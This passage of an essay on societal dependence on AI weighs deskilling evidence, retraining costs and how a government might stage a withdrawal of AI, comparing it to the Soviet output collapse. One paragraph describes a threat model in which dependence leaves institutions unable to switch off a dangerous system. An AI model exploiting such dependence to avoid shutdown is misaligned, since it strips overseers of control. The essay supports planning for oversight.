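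These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so the results may reflect a brief loss of effort more than a loss of ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that such experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

The most discussed evidence from actual work comes from four Polish medical centers where doctors began using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived. In the three months afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

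The drop is large, but the doctors may not have become less skilled. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it stopped working, apparently because they had learned from it.

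None of these studies covers the greater danger, which is that people never learn the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. If firms and students expect AI to take over a task, they stop paying for training in it, even before AI can do the task well. Suppose 5 percent of a country's remaining accountants retire each year and no one replaces them. After ten years, 40 percent are gone, even if those who remain have forgotten nothing. Restoring the old number could take many years, since the remaining accountants would have to train replacements while also doing the work of those who left.

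### Switching AI back on, or failing to switch it off

AI could also return much faster than a Soviet supply network. OpenAI restored its services on the day of the July outage, while most former Soviet republics needed well over a decade to regain their 1989 output. If researchers found and fixed a safety problem in two months, providers could restart the same models in the same data centers. A longer withdrawal would make restarting harder, because companies without revenue might sell equipment and lose engineers, much as idle Soviet factories did.

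Some developers also publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run such a model, even if its developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government cuts off access. Soviet factories had nothing comparable, since no one could copy a compressor plant. Copies are a good protection against losing access to AI, but they are a problem when a model is banned as unsafe, because a firm that secretly kept using it would have an advantage over competitors that obeyed the ban.

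Dependence on AI may also prevent a withdrawal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an organization can have the legal authority and physical access to disable a system but be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a gradual loss of human influence could weaken society's usual ways of correcting mistakes, perhaps permanently. Soviet leaders never decided to accept a fall in output of 30 to 40 percent. A government that expected a loss of that size might leave a dangerous system running, so a plan that reduced the loss would also make the threat to withdraw AI more believable.

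### Planning a withdrawal

A government with some choice about timing would have to decide which firms should stop using AI first. Suppose every product needs both freight and banking. In this invented example, each firm takes one month to switch to working without AI and operates at half its usual capacity during that month.

| Order of withdrawal | Output lost with no spare capacity (percent of a month's output) | Output lost if every firm has 20 percent spare capacity |
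|---|---|---|
| All freight firms in the first month, all banks in the second | 100 | 80 |
| All freight firms and banks in the first month | 50 | 40 |
| Half of each industry in the first month, the rest in the second | 50 | 20 |

Withdrawing AI from one industry at a time is the worst choice here, though it might seem the most cautious. It halves freight in one month and banking in the next, so the economy suffers the losses one after the other instead of at once. Withdrawing it from some of the firms in each industry at a time works best, but only if the firms still using AI have spare capacity to serve the customers of those changing over, and those customers can switch. A firm tied to one bank or carrier would not benefit.

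The example assumes that the change always takes one month. It would probably take longer if all firms tried to hire and train people at the same time, which is another reason to make the change in stages. A serious and immediate danger could still justify stopping everything at once.

Notice would give firms time to train people and find other ways of working. The Kostroma farm had no such time when its feed stopped coming. But a fixed end date also creates a risk, as it does for a state firm that everyone expects to close. Engineers at AI companies might leave months before the date, and the service could fail while hospitals and banks still needed it. A government could reduce this risk by paying key staff to stay until the end.

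Spare capacity is the hardest part to arrange in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, people who retain the necessary expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. All of these cost money every year, which puts firms that pay for them at a competitive disadvantage. Each firm would also ignore much of the benefit to its customers, as in the model by Elliott and colleagues. Governments might therefore have to require some essential services, such as payments, freight, power and hospitals, to practice working without AI for a few days each year. Four days was long enough for participants in a study by Oh and colleagues to discover which tasks they could no longer do comfortably without language models.

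Someone would also have to coordinate the change across industries, because a hospital can't return to normal if its drug supplier and its bank are still waiting for each other. Emergency loans or a reserve of trained staff could do what the outside load of steel did for the mine, the mill and the pump factory, if they went first to the firms that many others depend on. The coordinating office would need a current list of those firms before the withdrawal began, and would have to be able to work without AI.
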